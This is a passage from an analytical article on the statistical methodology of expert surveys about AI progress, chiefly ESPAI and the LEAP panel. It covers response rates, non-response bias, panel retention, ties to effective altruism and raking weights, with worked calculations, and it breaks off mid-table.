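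Publishing each group's answers separately would solve this only if the groups are large enough. With ten people, even if they were a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for the median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. An organiser who wants to compare top-cited researchers with practitioners needs to plan the comparison before sending invitations and recruit perhaps 50 or more of each. Otherwise it is better to report a single median and describe who contributed to it.

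### Which questions suit which group

Practitioners have the clearest advantage on questions about the next year or two, and top-cited researchers are more useful when the answer depends on methods that nobody has developed yet. The table applies this to some typical questions, based on the arguments above rather than on measured accuracy.

| Question | Better-placed group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
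| Best score on a benchmark within a year | Practitioners | They may have tested the next model, though some will waive the question |
| Tasks a leading laboratory could automate within a year | Practitioners | They know its staff, computing power and failed attempts |
| Limitations that will remain serious in 2030 | Both | Engineers know what is difficult now, and researchers know which problems have resisted several methods |
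| Date of HLMI | Top-cited researchers from several subfields | Inside knowledge of current models adds little over decades |
| Whether AI companies will act responsibly | Neither group alone | Practitioners would be judging their employers, and academics see less of what happens inside |

The advantage on HLMI is the least certain of these. Researchers with long careers have seen earlier methods look promising and then stall, which should help them judge the present ones. But that experience comes from years in the field rather than from citations. An organiser who wants it could set a quota for people with at least 20 years of research experience, whether or not they are famous.

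## Inviting people and keeping them on the panel

Most of the people organisers invite will not take part, whoever they are. Organisers can influence who does by how they word the invitation, how much they pay, how often they send reminders and how much work they ask for. If they are running a panel, they also have to keep people answering for months after they join.

### What the invitation gives away

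For the 2023 edition of ESPAI, AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 authors instead of publishing a link. A public link would have spread fastest among researchers who care about the subject, and AI Impacts could not have calculated a response rate without knowing how many people saw it.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so researchers who worry about human extinction, or are tired of hearing about it, had no obvious reason to accept or decline on that basis. But researchers who think long-range forecasts are worthless could still guess that the survey would ask for them, and they may also expect slower progress.

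Other clues in the email were links to earlier editions of the survey and the organisers' affiliations, which some recipients would associate with the AI safety community, the researchers who work mainly on preventing AI from causing a catastrophe. AI Impacts argues that the linked documents do not emphasise extinction, and that different logos and affiliations produced similar response rates. But similar response rates do not show that the logos had no effect on who responded. If a logo attracted one researcher for every one it put off, the response rate would stay the same while the mix of opinions changed. Comparing the answers of people who saw different logos would be a better test.

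About 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentioned human extinction. This gives a rough idea of where AI Impacts lost people. It had 18,459 working addresses. If the 2,778 respondents were 85 percent of those who looked, then:

people who looked = 2,778 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 3,270

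people who looked and left = 3,270 − 2,778 ≈ 490

people who never looked = 18,459 − 3,270 ≈ 15,190

By this calculation, about 97 percent of the non-respondents never saw a question, so the questionnaire can't have put them off. They may have disliked the email, missed it or been too busy.

Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the last page. AI Impacts calculates the worst case for its extinction questions by assuming that the missing 5 percent were the least worried people. If 100 people started, the true median would then be around the 45th-lowest of the 95 answers received, or slightly above the 47th percentile. If the least worried 5 percent of those who reached the end also skipped the question, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile. The answer at both percentiles is 5 percent, the same as the published median, probably because so many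 people choose that round number.

### Payment, notice and reminders

AI Impacts announced the 2023 survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50, or about $200 an hour, since the survey took roughly 15 minutes. It has varied the details over the years, including the payment, to find out what raises the response rate. Grace mentions a bill of about $100,000 and the misery of sending money to 2,000 people in many countries with different banking systems.

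Payment is mainly meant to give people who don't care about the subject a reason to answer. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 researchers on a list find AI forecasting fascinating and the other 800 find it dull. Without payment, 30 percent of the interested researchers (60 people) and 5 percent of the uninterested ones (40 people) reply, so the interested researchers are a fifth of the list but 60 percent of the respondents. With payment and reminders, 40 percent of the interested researchers (80 people) and 20 percent of the uninterested ones (160 people) reply, and the interested researchers' share of the respondents falls to a third.

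The response rate in this example rises from 10 to 24 percent, but a higher rate doesn't by itself improve the sample. If the reminders had worked only on the fascinated and doubled their replies to 120, the response rate would still have risen to 16 percent, but their share of the respondents would have grown to 75 percent. Organisers should therefore judge a payment or reminder by whom it adds, which they can do fairly easily by comparing people who replied to the first email with those who needed several.

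A fixed payment introduces its own bias, since $50 matters more to a doctoral student than to a senior engineer at an AI company. Paying senior people more might help, but it would be awkward to explain to the others.

### How the response rates compare

The first ESPAI, in 2016, had a response rate of 21 percent, and Zhang and colleagues' 2019 follow-up got responses from 17 percent of everyone they contacted. AI Impacts reports 15 percent for 2023 and defends that rate by citing Hamilton's 2003 analysis, which found a median response rate of 26 percent across 199 surveys. Hamilton also found that larger invitation lists tended to have lower rates, with around 10 percent expected for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Specialised groups such as scientists also commonly had lower response rates.

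By that standard, ESPAI's 15 percent response rate is good. Hamilton's figures date from 2003, and researchers presumably receive many more survey requests now, so response rates may have fallen. If they have, ESPAI's result is even better, but the comparison is too rough to prove much.

Most of the AI surveys fit Hamilton's pattern. The number of people contacted for ESPAI 2016, shown in the table, was calculated from its 352 respondents and its response rate.

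| Survey | People contacted | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 549 | 31% |
| ESPAI 2016 | about 1,700 | 21% |
| Pew | 7,933 | 12% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 at working addresses | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 7.6% started, 4% analysed |

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 addresses for each of the last two editions of ESPAI, so the size of the list can't explain the fall between them. It had surveyed authors in three consecutive years, and some who had already answered once or twice may have grown tired of taking part. The number of people invited by mistake in 2024 may also have contributed, if they were less interested than the intended recipients.

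Response rates also depend on whom the organisers count. ESPAI's 2,778 respondents in 2023 were 15 percent of the people at working addresses, 14 percent of all the addresses AI Impacts found and 13 percent of the authors it wanted to reach. When AI Impacts compares its 15 percent with 4 percent for O'Donovan and colleagues, it uses its own most favourable figure and the other survey's least favourable one. It also notes that O'Donovan's team apparently excluded 20 percent of completed surveys. Adding those back would raise the 4 percent to about 5.

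ESPAI's response rate is still higher on a stricter measure. Counting only people who reached the last page, as a share of every address found, its rate is about 13 percent. But O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to five times as many people, so a lower rate was to be expected and doesn't show that they tried less hard.

### What a panel asks of its members

Experts are asked to give ESPAI 15 minutes once, while joining LEAP is an open-ended commitment. Murphy and colleagues describe roughly monthly surveys of five or six forecasting questions, each with a written explanation, and tell experts to expect 30 to 40 minutes per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes, probably an underestimate because the timer stops whenever someone leaves the page, even to look something up. At 12 surveys a year, that is almost nine hours.

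Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or $166.67 per completed survey. Each survey takes them 44 minutes, so they earn about $227 an hour, close to ESPAI's rate. Superforecasters receive half as much per survey and spend a median of 90 minutes on it, which works out to about $56 an hour, so they evidently take part for other reasons too. If all 339 experts completed every survey, they would receive $678,000 a year, nearly seven times what ESPAI paid to about eight times as many people.

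LEAP also offers prizes for accuracy, based on what statisticians call proper scoring rules. These are formulas under which people expect to do best by stating what they really believe. The best-known is the Brier score:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30 percent and reports 30 percent has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If they report 50 percent to seem open-minded, or 10 percent to seem sceptical, the expected penalty rises to 0.25.

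Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasts were more accurate under such rules than without rewards. The incentive is strongest for questions that will be answered soon, because few people will take much extra care over a forecast for 2040 for a prize they might collect in 15 years. Each survey also offers prizes for the best written explanations. Human and AI judges award these using criteria that the organisers keep secret, so that nobody can write to please the judges.

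Paying people for each survey and offering prizes for good work should attract conscientious people. It may also attract people who enjoy forecasting, which most experts have never tried. Someone who knows a lot about AI but dislikes making numerical forecasts is unlikely to sign up for a year of surveys.

### LEAP's participation by field

The first two numerical columns below come from Murphy and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them. The lists include names added later. A participant is someone who completed at least one survey.

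| Field | Names on the full list | Participants | Participation rate | Names per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 12 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 12 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 9 |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 14 |

Company staff were the hardest to recruit. An engineer at a well-funded company may care little about an extra $167 a month, may worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, and gains little professionally from helping with a research project. For a policy researcher, contributing to a survey that policymakers might read is similar to their usual work. The organisers compensated for the poor response by putting far more company staff on the invitation list. This produced a reasonably large industry group, but its members were more willing to take part than most of their colleagues.

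A 7 percent rate is not directly comparable to ESPAI's 15 percent because the two measure different decisions. Many of the researchers who spent 15 minutes on ESPAI would presumably have refused a monthly commitment.

The participants in the table add up to 280, but Murphy and colleagues count 339 people on the expert panel. Both counts cover people who completed at least one survey, and neither comes with an explanation of the gap. Sorting people by current employer instead of original list would change the numbers in each field but not the total. The smaller count may leave out people who joined on somebody's recommendation, or it may be older.

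It is also unclear whether the 280 are sorted by original list or by current employer. Murphy and colleagues imply that they are sorted by original list, but the shares they give elsewhere for respondents sorted by current employer match the 280 and not the 339. The rates for individual fields are therefore approximate. If all 339 experts came from these lists, the overall rate would be 8.4 percent. Industry has the lowest rate whichever count is right.

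### Asking members to recommend others

LEAP's organisers also used referral sampling, inviting people whom earlier invitees recommended. This is useful where no good list of experts exists. For example, a company may keep its researchers' names off its website, but other researchers usually know who they are.

People asked to recommend panelists may recommend their friends. If the first recruits lean towards one opinion and each suggests like-minded colleagues, the panel will lean further that way with every round. This is a particular concern in a field with close-knit communities. Even in ESPAI, which does not ask for recommendations, a few people wrote to AI Impacts to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had been invited.

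Murphy and colleagues ask each person to name two people they expect to largely agree with and two they expect to largely disagree with, and leave room for further suggestions. This balances the recommendations between the two sides but doesn't make them representative of the field. Suppose 80 percent of a field expects rapid progress and 20 percent expects slow progress. Every member names two people from each side, so if everyone named joins, half of the new members will expect slow progress, although only a fifth of the field does.

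The rule also brings in only people a member has already heard of. Two economists who disagree about AI and growth may have argued about it at the same conferences for years. They share sources, methods and probably many assumptions, so recruiting the second adds less variety than it seems to.

Recommendations produced 172 extra invitees. That is only as many names as 43 people would supply if each gave four new ones, so either most members left the question blank or many of the people they named were already on the lists. To stay on the panel, a recommended person had to pass one of three tests:

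- meeting the requirements of one of LEAP's other sources, such as working at a listed think tank
- having more than 1,000 academic citations
- having more than 300 citations, for a doctoral student or postgraduate researcher

Only seven of the recommended people who enrolled failed all three tests. Those who passed had 11.6 years of experience on average, and 75 percent had a postgraduate degree. The tests check that a person is established, but they don't spread recommendations across different circles. They also exclude some of the people for whom referral would be most useful, such as buyers of AI systems who have no citations.

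The organisers leave recommended people out of the targets they use for weighting but still count those people's answers. As a simple extra safeguard, they could record who recommended whom and limit how many members can join through any one person or institution. Publishing a second median that excludes the recommended members would show whether their answers had changed the result.

### Drop-out between waves

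Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing each survey, or wave, fell by 23 percent from the first to the second and by 4 percent from the second to the third. One would expect the larger drop to come first, since people who find the surveys tedious can discover this after one.

The 23 percent figure does not fit the other published numbers, however. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in the second wave, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. If that was 23 percent fewer than in the first wave, the first wave would have had 360 experts, more than the 339 who completed any of the first three. The largest possible fall is 18 percent:

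(339 − 277) ÷ 339 = 18%

The percentages probably describe all participants together. The second wave also had 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, bringing the total to 1,357. If that was 23 percent fewer than in the first wave, the first wave had about 1,760 people. This is possible, because roughly 1,800 took part in at least one of the three waves.

The same seems to be true of the 4 percent. Murphy and colleagues also give each field's percentage fall from the second wave to the third, which can be combined with the second-wave numbers to work out how many experts were involved.

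| Field | Second wave | Fall to third wave | Fewer people (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60 | 1.7% | 1 |
| Computer science | 63 | 4.7% | 3 |
| Industry | 57 | 5.3% | 3 |
| Policy | 97 | 7.2% | 7 |
| All experts | 277 | about 5% | 14 |

The policy group lost seven people and the economists lost one. The policy group's rate of loss was four times as high, but with such small numbers the difference could easily be chance. Not everyone who missed a wave had left for good, since some may have been on holiday or short of time and answered again the following month.

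At least 60 percent of the experts who answered the panel's first wave also completed the eighth, nine months later, in April and May 2026. That is a respectable result for unusually demanding surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves. It doesn't separate the two groups, but at most 60 of the 264 can have been superforecasters, so at least 204 were experts. No more than 339 experts can have answered the first wave.

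The first and eighth waves both included a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies up to level 10. Among the experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Comparing everyone in the first wave with everyone in the eighth could have shown the same rise even if no one had changed their mind. For example, a fifth of the experts could have averaged 7.06 in the first wave and then left, while the rest averaged 8.06 in both waves.

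Matching people this way removes the effect of departures on the trend, but the trend then describes only those who stayed, who may follow AI news more closely than those who left.

Readers need to know how many people answered each wave. The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, but *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the main results, does not say how many people responded. A count for each field, next to the medians, would show whether a group such as industry had become too small for its median to mean much.

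## Describing the panel and checking it against those who did not answer

In a useful report, organisers state how senior the respondents are, where they work, and how they differ from the people on the list who did not reply. Organisers often say that they surveyed "top experts" or "leading researchers", but readers can't check these phrases, which usually describe the people invited better than the people who answered.

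### What a useful description contains

LEAP's description of its panel is one of the more informative because Murphy and colleagues give figures for each field that a reader could compare with those of another panel.

| Field | People | Position or employer | Median citations | Share with citation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions | 7,100 | 95% |
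| Industry | 76 | 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia | 9,100 | 59% |
| Economics | 68 | 54 professors; 30 of the 68 at top-50 institutions | 2,200 | 96% |
| Policy | 119 | 75 at 17 named organisations | not given | not given |

The paper's summary correctly says that the panel includes top-cited scientists and key technical staff at frontier AI companies. It leaves out that almost three quarters of the industry group work outside the five leading companies, and that nearly half of the computer scientists are not professors.

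The median citation count for the industry group leaves out the 41 percent of its members without citation data, so it doesn't show that company staff are the most cited people on the panel.

A median is still a better choice than an average here. The top-cited computer scientists who responded average about 120,000 citations each. Ten such people would bring the average for all 76 computer scientists to almost 16,000, even if the other 66 had no citations.

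The policy group is the hardest to picture. Murphy and colleagues name the 17 organisations but don't say how many people each supplied, so one think tank could have supplied five members or 30. These numbers could affect the forecasts, because the organisations range from Epoch AI, which mostly collects data, to the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. Job titles or years of experience would also help, since the description doesn't distinguish a director from a new analyst.

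Grace and colleagues describe the respondents to the 2022 and 2023 editions of ESPAI as researchers who had published in top-tier venues. "Top-tier" describes the venues, but a reader could easily take it to describe the researchers. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, about as long as a doctorate takes.

### Looking up the people who did not reply

Checking whether respondents resemble the people who ignored the invitation requires information on both groups, and the simplest way to get it is to look them up in public sources. For the 2016 edition of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to compare 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not responded. Elsewhere they count 352 respondents, so the larger figure may include people who answered just part of the survey.

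| Characteristic | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.01 |
| Average years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 | below 0.001 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.02 |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |

Grace and colleagues call these differences small, which is generous. Respondents had 39 percent fewer citations on average, and women were only about half as common among them. But a difference in who answers biases the result only if the people concerned also give different answers:

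bias from one characteristic = (group's share of respondents − its share of everyone invited) × (group's average answer − everyone else's average answer)

In 2016 neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected HLMI, so the second bracket is probably close to zero for both, and the scarcity of senior researchers probably did little to distort the dates. Respondents and non-respondents differed so little in the region of their first degree that chance could explain the gap, but respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those educated in North America. Organisers who look only for statistically significant differences between respondents and non-respondents could therefore worry about the wrong characteristic.

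Zhang and colleagues made a similar check in their 2019 follow-up. They looked up 446 non-respondents and found that the people who responded had lower h-indexes and were more likely to work in universities.

For the 2023 edition of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people with first degrees from Asia were 84 percent as likely. Roughly one in ten of the women invited responded, about 66 percent of the average rate.

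The formula gives a rough size for the last of these effects. About 39 percent of the respondents whose region is known took their first degree in Asia. If they responded at 84 percent of the average rate, they made up about 46 percent of everyone invited. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents, so:

bias = (0.39 − 0.46) × (−11 years) ≈ +0.8 years

This makes the published date perhaps ten months too late. The estimate is approximate because ESPAI's combined date isn't a simple average, but an error of that size is tiny compared with the disagreement among respondents.

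In all three comparisons, highly cited researchers were less likely to respond, and company researchers were also less likely to respond in 2019 and 2023. Anyone planning a similar survey should expect the same and invite more of both groups.

Public records are an imperfect check because the people who are hardest to look up may be the most unusual. An engineer at a secretive company, for example, is less likely than a professor to have a public profile. In 2016 the team could not establish where 12.5 percent of non-respondents had taken their first degree, compared with 8.4 percent of respondents, and its averages for citations and seniority leave out anyone with missing data.

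The other, more fundamental weakness is that a profile on a university website doesn't show what its owner thinks about AI. Two researchers of the same age, with the same citations and the same type of employer, may disagree completely about whether AI is dangerous, and that disagreement could be why only one of them replied. The 2016 team claims to rule out a large bias only from the characteristics it measured.

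### Comparing LEAP's respondents with its invitation list

Murphy and colleagues recorded affiliations that are more closely related to opinion. They compared LEAP's first-wave respondents with everyone on the original invitation list, rather than only with the people who had declined. This makes any gap look a little smaller, because the respondents are on the list too:

gap with everyone invited = (1 − response rate) × gap with non-respondents

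At LEAP's participation rate of about 7 percent, the two gaps are almost the same size. In a survey with a 50 percent participation rate, the first gap would be half as large as the second.

| Characteristic | Original list | First-wave respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 40 | 37 |
| Average experience | 14 years | 12 years |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% |
| Has ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% |
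| Works at a top AI laboratory | 18% | 8% |

The two groups were nearly identical in gender and education. The top-cited computer scientists who responded averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited, but Murphy and colleagues do not consider this difference clear. Respondents were slightly younger and less experienced, as in ESPAI.

The last two rows of the table are the important ones. Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement that tries to use resources where they will do the most good. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems, so their forecasts may differ from those of other experts. Relative to their numbers on the list, people with ties to the movement were 2.4 times as likely as others to be among the respondents:

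(28 ÷ 14) ÷ (72 ÷ 86) ≈ 2.4

The same calculation gives 0.4 for staff of top laboratories, so LEAP has too few of the people who know most about unreleased models. It also has too many people from a movement with a particular interest in AI risk.

It would be a mistake to attribute the whole of either gap to individual willingness. Some respondents joined through later invitations or recommendations, while the comparison uses only the original list. The mix of fields also changed. Policy experts were 16 percent of the people invited, by Murphy and colleagues' count, but 35 percent of the panel. Suppose 40 percent of policy experts and 9 percent of everyone else have ties to effective altruism, and that within each field these people are no keener than their colleagues. The share with ties would still rise:

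on the list: 0.16 × 40 + 0.84 × 9 ≈ 14 percent

on the panel: 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 9 ≈ 20 percent

With these invented percentages, the mix of fields would account for almost half of the rise from 14 to 28 percent.

Something similar probably happened with staff at the top laboratories, who fell from 18 percent of those invited to 8 percent of respondents. Industry staff as a whole were 36 percent of those invited and 23 percent of first-wave respondents. If all the laboratory staff belonged to the industry group, they were half of its invitees, and would have been 11.5 percent of respondents if they had answered at the same rate as other industry staff. Most of the fall from 18 to 8 percent would then reflect the reluctance of company staff in general, and the rest would reflect greater reluctance at the top laboratories. Comparing invitees with respondents separately within each field would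 show how much of each gap is due to the mix of fields.

### How LEAP identified ties to effective altruism

Murphy and colleagues count a person as affiliated with effective altruism if any of the following is true:

- the person or their employer has, or once had, funding ties to the movement
- the person publicly endorses it
- the person describes themselves as part of it or close to it
- the person's work focuses on effective altruism, AI safety, global catastrophic risks or existential risks

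They say they chose permissive criteria to measure an upper limit. The rule certainly overcounts, since it includes a critic of effective altruism whose think tank once accepted a grant, and an engineer who studies the reliability of AI systems and has never heard of the movement. LEAP's organisers would presumably qualify too, because the panel received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely associated with effective altruism.

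Some of the difference between the two groups could also come from the coding. Coders can more easily find out how people describe themselves when those people have joined a panel than when they have only a staff page to go on. If the coders knew more about respondents than about other invitees, they would have found more ties among the respondents.

A loose definition of ties gives an upper limit on the number of people with ties but not on the bias, because it can mix a small, eager group with a larger, indifferent one. Suppose 4 percent of invitees are committed to the movement, another 10 percent have a distant link, such as an employer's old grant, and the two groups together make up 28 percent of respondents. If the distantly linked people responded at the same rate as those with no ties, they would be about 8 percent of respondents. The committed people would be the other 20 percent,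 five times their share of invitees.

Reporting the criteria separately would let readers see whether people who endorse effective altruism were overrepresented, or only those whose employers had taken money from it.

The extra people matter to the extent that they change the forecasts. If those with ties put the chance of an event 20 percentage points higher than everyone else, raising their share from 14 to 28 percent would raise the average forecast by 2.8 points. Murphy and colleagues found no meaningful change in the overall results when they gave this group less weight.

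### Asking non-respondents directly

Researchers can learn what non-respondents think only by getting some of them to answer. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered their survey and received three replies.

Getting replies from non-respondents is a better check than looking up their citations, because the replies are forecasts, so nobody has to guess how a person's background affects their opinions. But three replies support almost no conclusion. If 60 percent of non-respondents would give a later date for HLMI than the published median, there would still be a 35 percent chance that at least two of three chosen at random would give an earlier one, wrongly suggesting that most non-respondents expect HLMI sooner. The three people who eventually replied may also have little in common with the 25 who did not.

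Payment is another form of pressure to respond. Before the main 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to about 1,000 of the researchers on their list and nothing to another 1,000. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so Grace and colleagues extended the offer to everyone. If they assigned people to the two groups at random, comparing the groups' answers would show whether money attracts people with different opinions. With perhaps 100 replies in each group, only a large difference would be detectable, but the comparison would require no new data.

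AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect on the results. This is a good idea, since someone who finds the subject silly might ignore a $50 offer but still spend 15 minutes on the survey for $500.

### Are people who worry about AI risk more likely to answer?

The most serious accusation against these surveys is that researchers who fear an AI catastrophe are more eager to take part. This would bias the answers and make the field look more worried than it is, even if the list of conferences were perfect. Scientific American's headline accused the 2023 edition of ESPAI of exaggerating apocalyptic risks, but Mitchell's objection in that article was about coverage, because conferences were missing from the list.

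LEAP provides the best outside evidence that ESPAI's respondents may be unrepresentative, since people with ties to effective altruism were clearly overrepresented among LEAP's own respondents. But LEAP takes far more time to complete than ESPAI, so it probably depends more on enthusiasts.

AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take its survey, and reports that many of them know about it and like it. But it considers them too few to matter. Only 10.3 percent of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and almost any AI safety researcher would give that answer.

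This argument is strong for the median. If the highly interested 10.3 percent were all among the most worried and AI Impacts removed them, the new median would be at about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which is still 5 percent. The average is more sensitive. Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI an average chance of 9 percent. If the highly interested averaged 30 percent, everyone else averaged 6.6 percent. If the highly interested should have been only half as large a share of respondents, the correct overall average would be about 7.8 percent.

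AI Impacts also points out that 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, despite the questions about extinction. But almost all the non-respondents never opened it. People who had nearly finished also had a stronger reason to continue than people deciding whether to open the email, because quitting meant giving up $50 they had almost earned.

The argument is also weaker for the 2022 edition. Grace and colleagues report that only 536 of its 738 respondents, or 73 percent, finished. In the worst case, the 27 percent who dropped out were the least worried. The true median would then be at about the 32nd percentile of the complete answers (for every 100 people who started, the 23rd-lowest of 73). There is no particular reason to think that worry about AI explains who left, but the drop-out rate in 2022 was too high to limit the possible bias as tightly as the 2023 rate does.

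AI Impacts also defends its survey by pointing out that the invitation was vague, though some people could still have recognised the organisers. Emails with different logos got similar response rates, which is weak evidence that recognising them made no difference. AI Impacts admits that this comparison was not a careful experiment, because it changed other parts of the email at the same time.

The results from 2016 are more persuasive. Hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then, and the response rate was higher than in 2023, but the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both years. If recognition of the organisers explained the concern, the figure should have risen as they became better known.

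The last and most direct defence is that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was the same 5 percent among people who had thought little about the subject. It had come up in conversation a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried.

This makes it very unlikely that committed AI safety researchers produced the 5 percent figure. It does not show whether nonrespondents who have thought little about AI risk would give the same answer. A researcher who finds the subject absurd may never think about it and never answer surveys about the future of AI. The median is also insensitive here, because so many people answer exactly 5 percent that it could stay the same while the proportion giving 10 or 20 percent changed a good deal.

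Sceptics who deliberately stay away would cause the same bias as enthusiasts who rush to answer. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them objected that the research was likely to distract from other problems or help campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve volunteers out of thousands of non-respondents are a poor basis for an estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of such objectors could be anywhere from 2 to 48 percent.

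AI Impacts suggests that about 10 percent of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, and thinks even this is probably too high. At a 15 percent response rate, that would be 8.5 of every 100 people contacted. If all of them would have put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, then:

position of the true median = (50 − 8.5) ÷ 91.5 ≈ 45th percentile of the published answers

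The median would still be 5 percent. If 30 percent of non-respondents were objectors of this kind, the true median would be at about the 33rd percentile and might well be lower.

At least one bias works in the opposite direction. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave a median extinction risk of 10 percent, twice that of respondents educated in Europe or North America. AI Impacts notes that correcting this bias would make the sample look slightly more worried.

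### The worst case

All these arguments depend on some assumption about the people who did not answer, but we can also calculate what the data show without one. In 2023, 15 percent of the people contacted responded, and 38 percent of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Anywhere from none to all of the non-respondents could share this view.

lowest possible share = 0.15 × 38 = 5.7 percent

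highest possible share = 5.7 + 85 = 90.7 percent

The range is 85 percentage points wide because 85 percent of those invited did not answer. Sending more invitations would not narrow it unless a larger proportion replied. The range is wider for LEAP, where about 7 percent of those invited took part. Murphy and colleagues report that 23 percent of LEAP's experts expect AI to score at least 90 percent on FrontierMath by 2030. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 2 to 95 percent.

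The problem is even worse for a median, because if fewer than half of the people respond, the rest could all hold the same view and the true median could be anything. Among the surveys and groups with a known response rate, only Müller and Bostrom's group from the general AI conferences avoids this problem, since 72 of 111 people replied. Even there, the true median could be as low as the 17th of the 72 answers or as high as the 56th.

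Nobody believes the extreme cases, but the same arithmetic can show how much bias it would take to overturn a particular claim. In the 2023 edition of ESPAI, 57.8 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. This would no longer be a majority view among everyone contacted if fewer than 48.6 percent of non-respondents shared it:

0.15 × 57.8 + 0.85 × 48.6 ≈ 50 percent

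A modest difference in willingness to respond could have produced the survey's majority. It would be enough if 17.3 percent of the researchers who see at least a 5 percent risk responded, compared with 12.7 percent of those who don't. The claim that most AI researchers hold this view is therefore less secure than AI Impacts suggests. AI Impacts has good evidence that AI safety activists did not flood the survey, but a slight reluctance to respond among thousands of mildly sceptical researchers would be much harder to detect.

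A safer claim is that people who put the risk at 10 percent or more are not a tiny fringe. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 23 percent, compared with 38 percent among respondents. The bias would have to be implausibly strong for their true share to be tiny.

A small follow-up survey would narrow the range considerably. Suppose AI Impacts chose 200 non-respondents at random, offered them $500 each, and persuaded 100 to answer. This would cost $50,000, about half of what it paid respondents in 2023. Because the 200 are a random sample, the 100 who answered would represent half of all non-respondents, and the unknown part of the population would shrink from 85 to 42.5 percent. If 30 of the 100 gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, then:

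lowest possible share = 5.7 + 0.425 × 30 ≈ 18 percent

highest possible share = 18 + 42.5 ≈ 61 percent

Sampling error would widen these limits by a few points. Even so, 100 answers from reluctant people would reduce the uncertainty far more than another 2,000 from people who replied to the first email.

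## Reweighting the answers to match the original list

When some kinds of people reply more readily than others, organisers can correct part of the imbalance by weighting the answers. People from underrepresented groups then count for more than one person each, and people from overrepresented groups for less. LEAP's organisers use *raking*, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the process until the weighted panel matches known totals. They aim to make the panel resemble the people they first invited, who had fewer ties to effective altruism and were more likely to work at a leading laboratory than the respondents.

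### Why raking takes one characteristic at a time

The most thorough way to weight a panel would be to match every combination of characteristics, such as European men aged 30 to 44 with a doctorate and a job at a top laboratory. LEAP's organisers weight on eight characteristics, each with between two and four categories. In the order experience, age, effective altruism, gender, continent, education, laboratory and field, the number of combinations is:

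4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 6,144

With 339 experts, at least 5,805 combinations would be empty, and an empty combination contains nobody whose weight the organisers could raise.

Raking needs only the total for each characteristic. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, describe it as the most common weighting method for opinion polls. It works as follows:

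1. Give everyone a weight of 1.
2. Choose one characteristic, and multiply the weights in each of its categories by the target share divided by the current weighted share.
3. Do the same for the next characteristic, which usually pushes the previous one slightly off target.
4. Keep going through the characteristics until all of them match.

### An example with 100 respondents

Suppose 100 experts answer a survey. Two have ties to effective altruism and a job at a top laboratory, 26 have only the ties, six have only the job, and 66 have neither. On the invitation list, 14 percent have the ties and 18 percent have the job.

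The organiser adjusts for ties first. The 28 people who have them should count as 14, so each person's weight falls to 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5. The other 72 should count as 86, so each of their weights rises to 86 ÷ 72 = 1.194.

The eight laboratory staff now count as 8.17 people but should count as 18. The organiser multiplies their weights by 18 ÷ 8.17 = 2.204 and everyone else's by 82 ÷ 91.83 = 0.893. This reduces the share with ties from 14 to 13.8 percent, so she needs a second round.

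| Step | Both | Ties only | Job only | Neither | All with ties | All with job |
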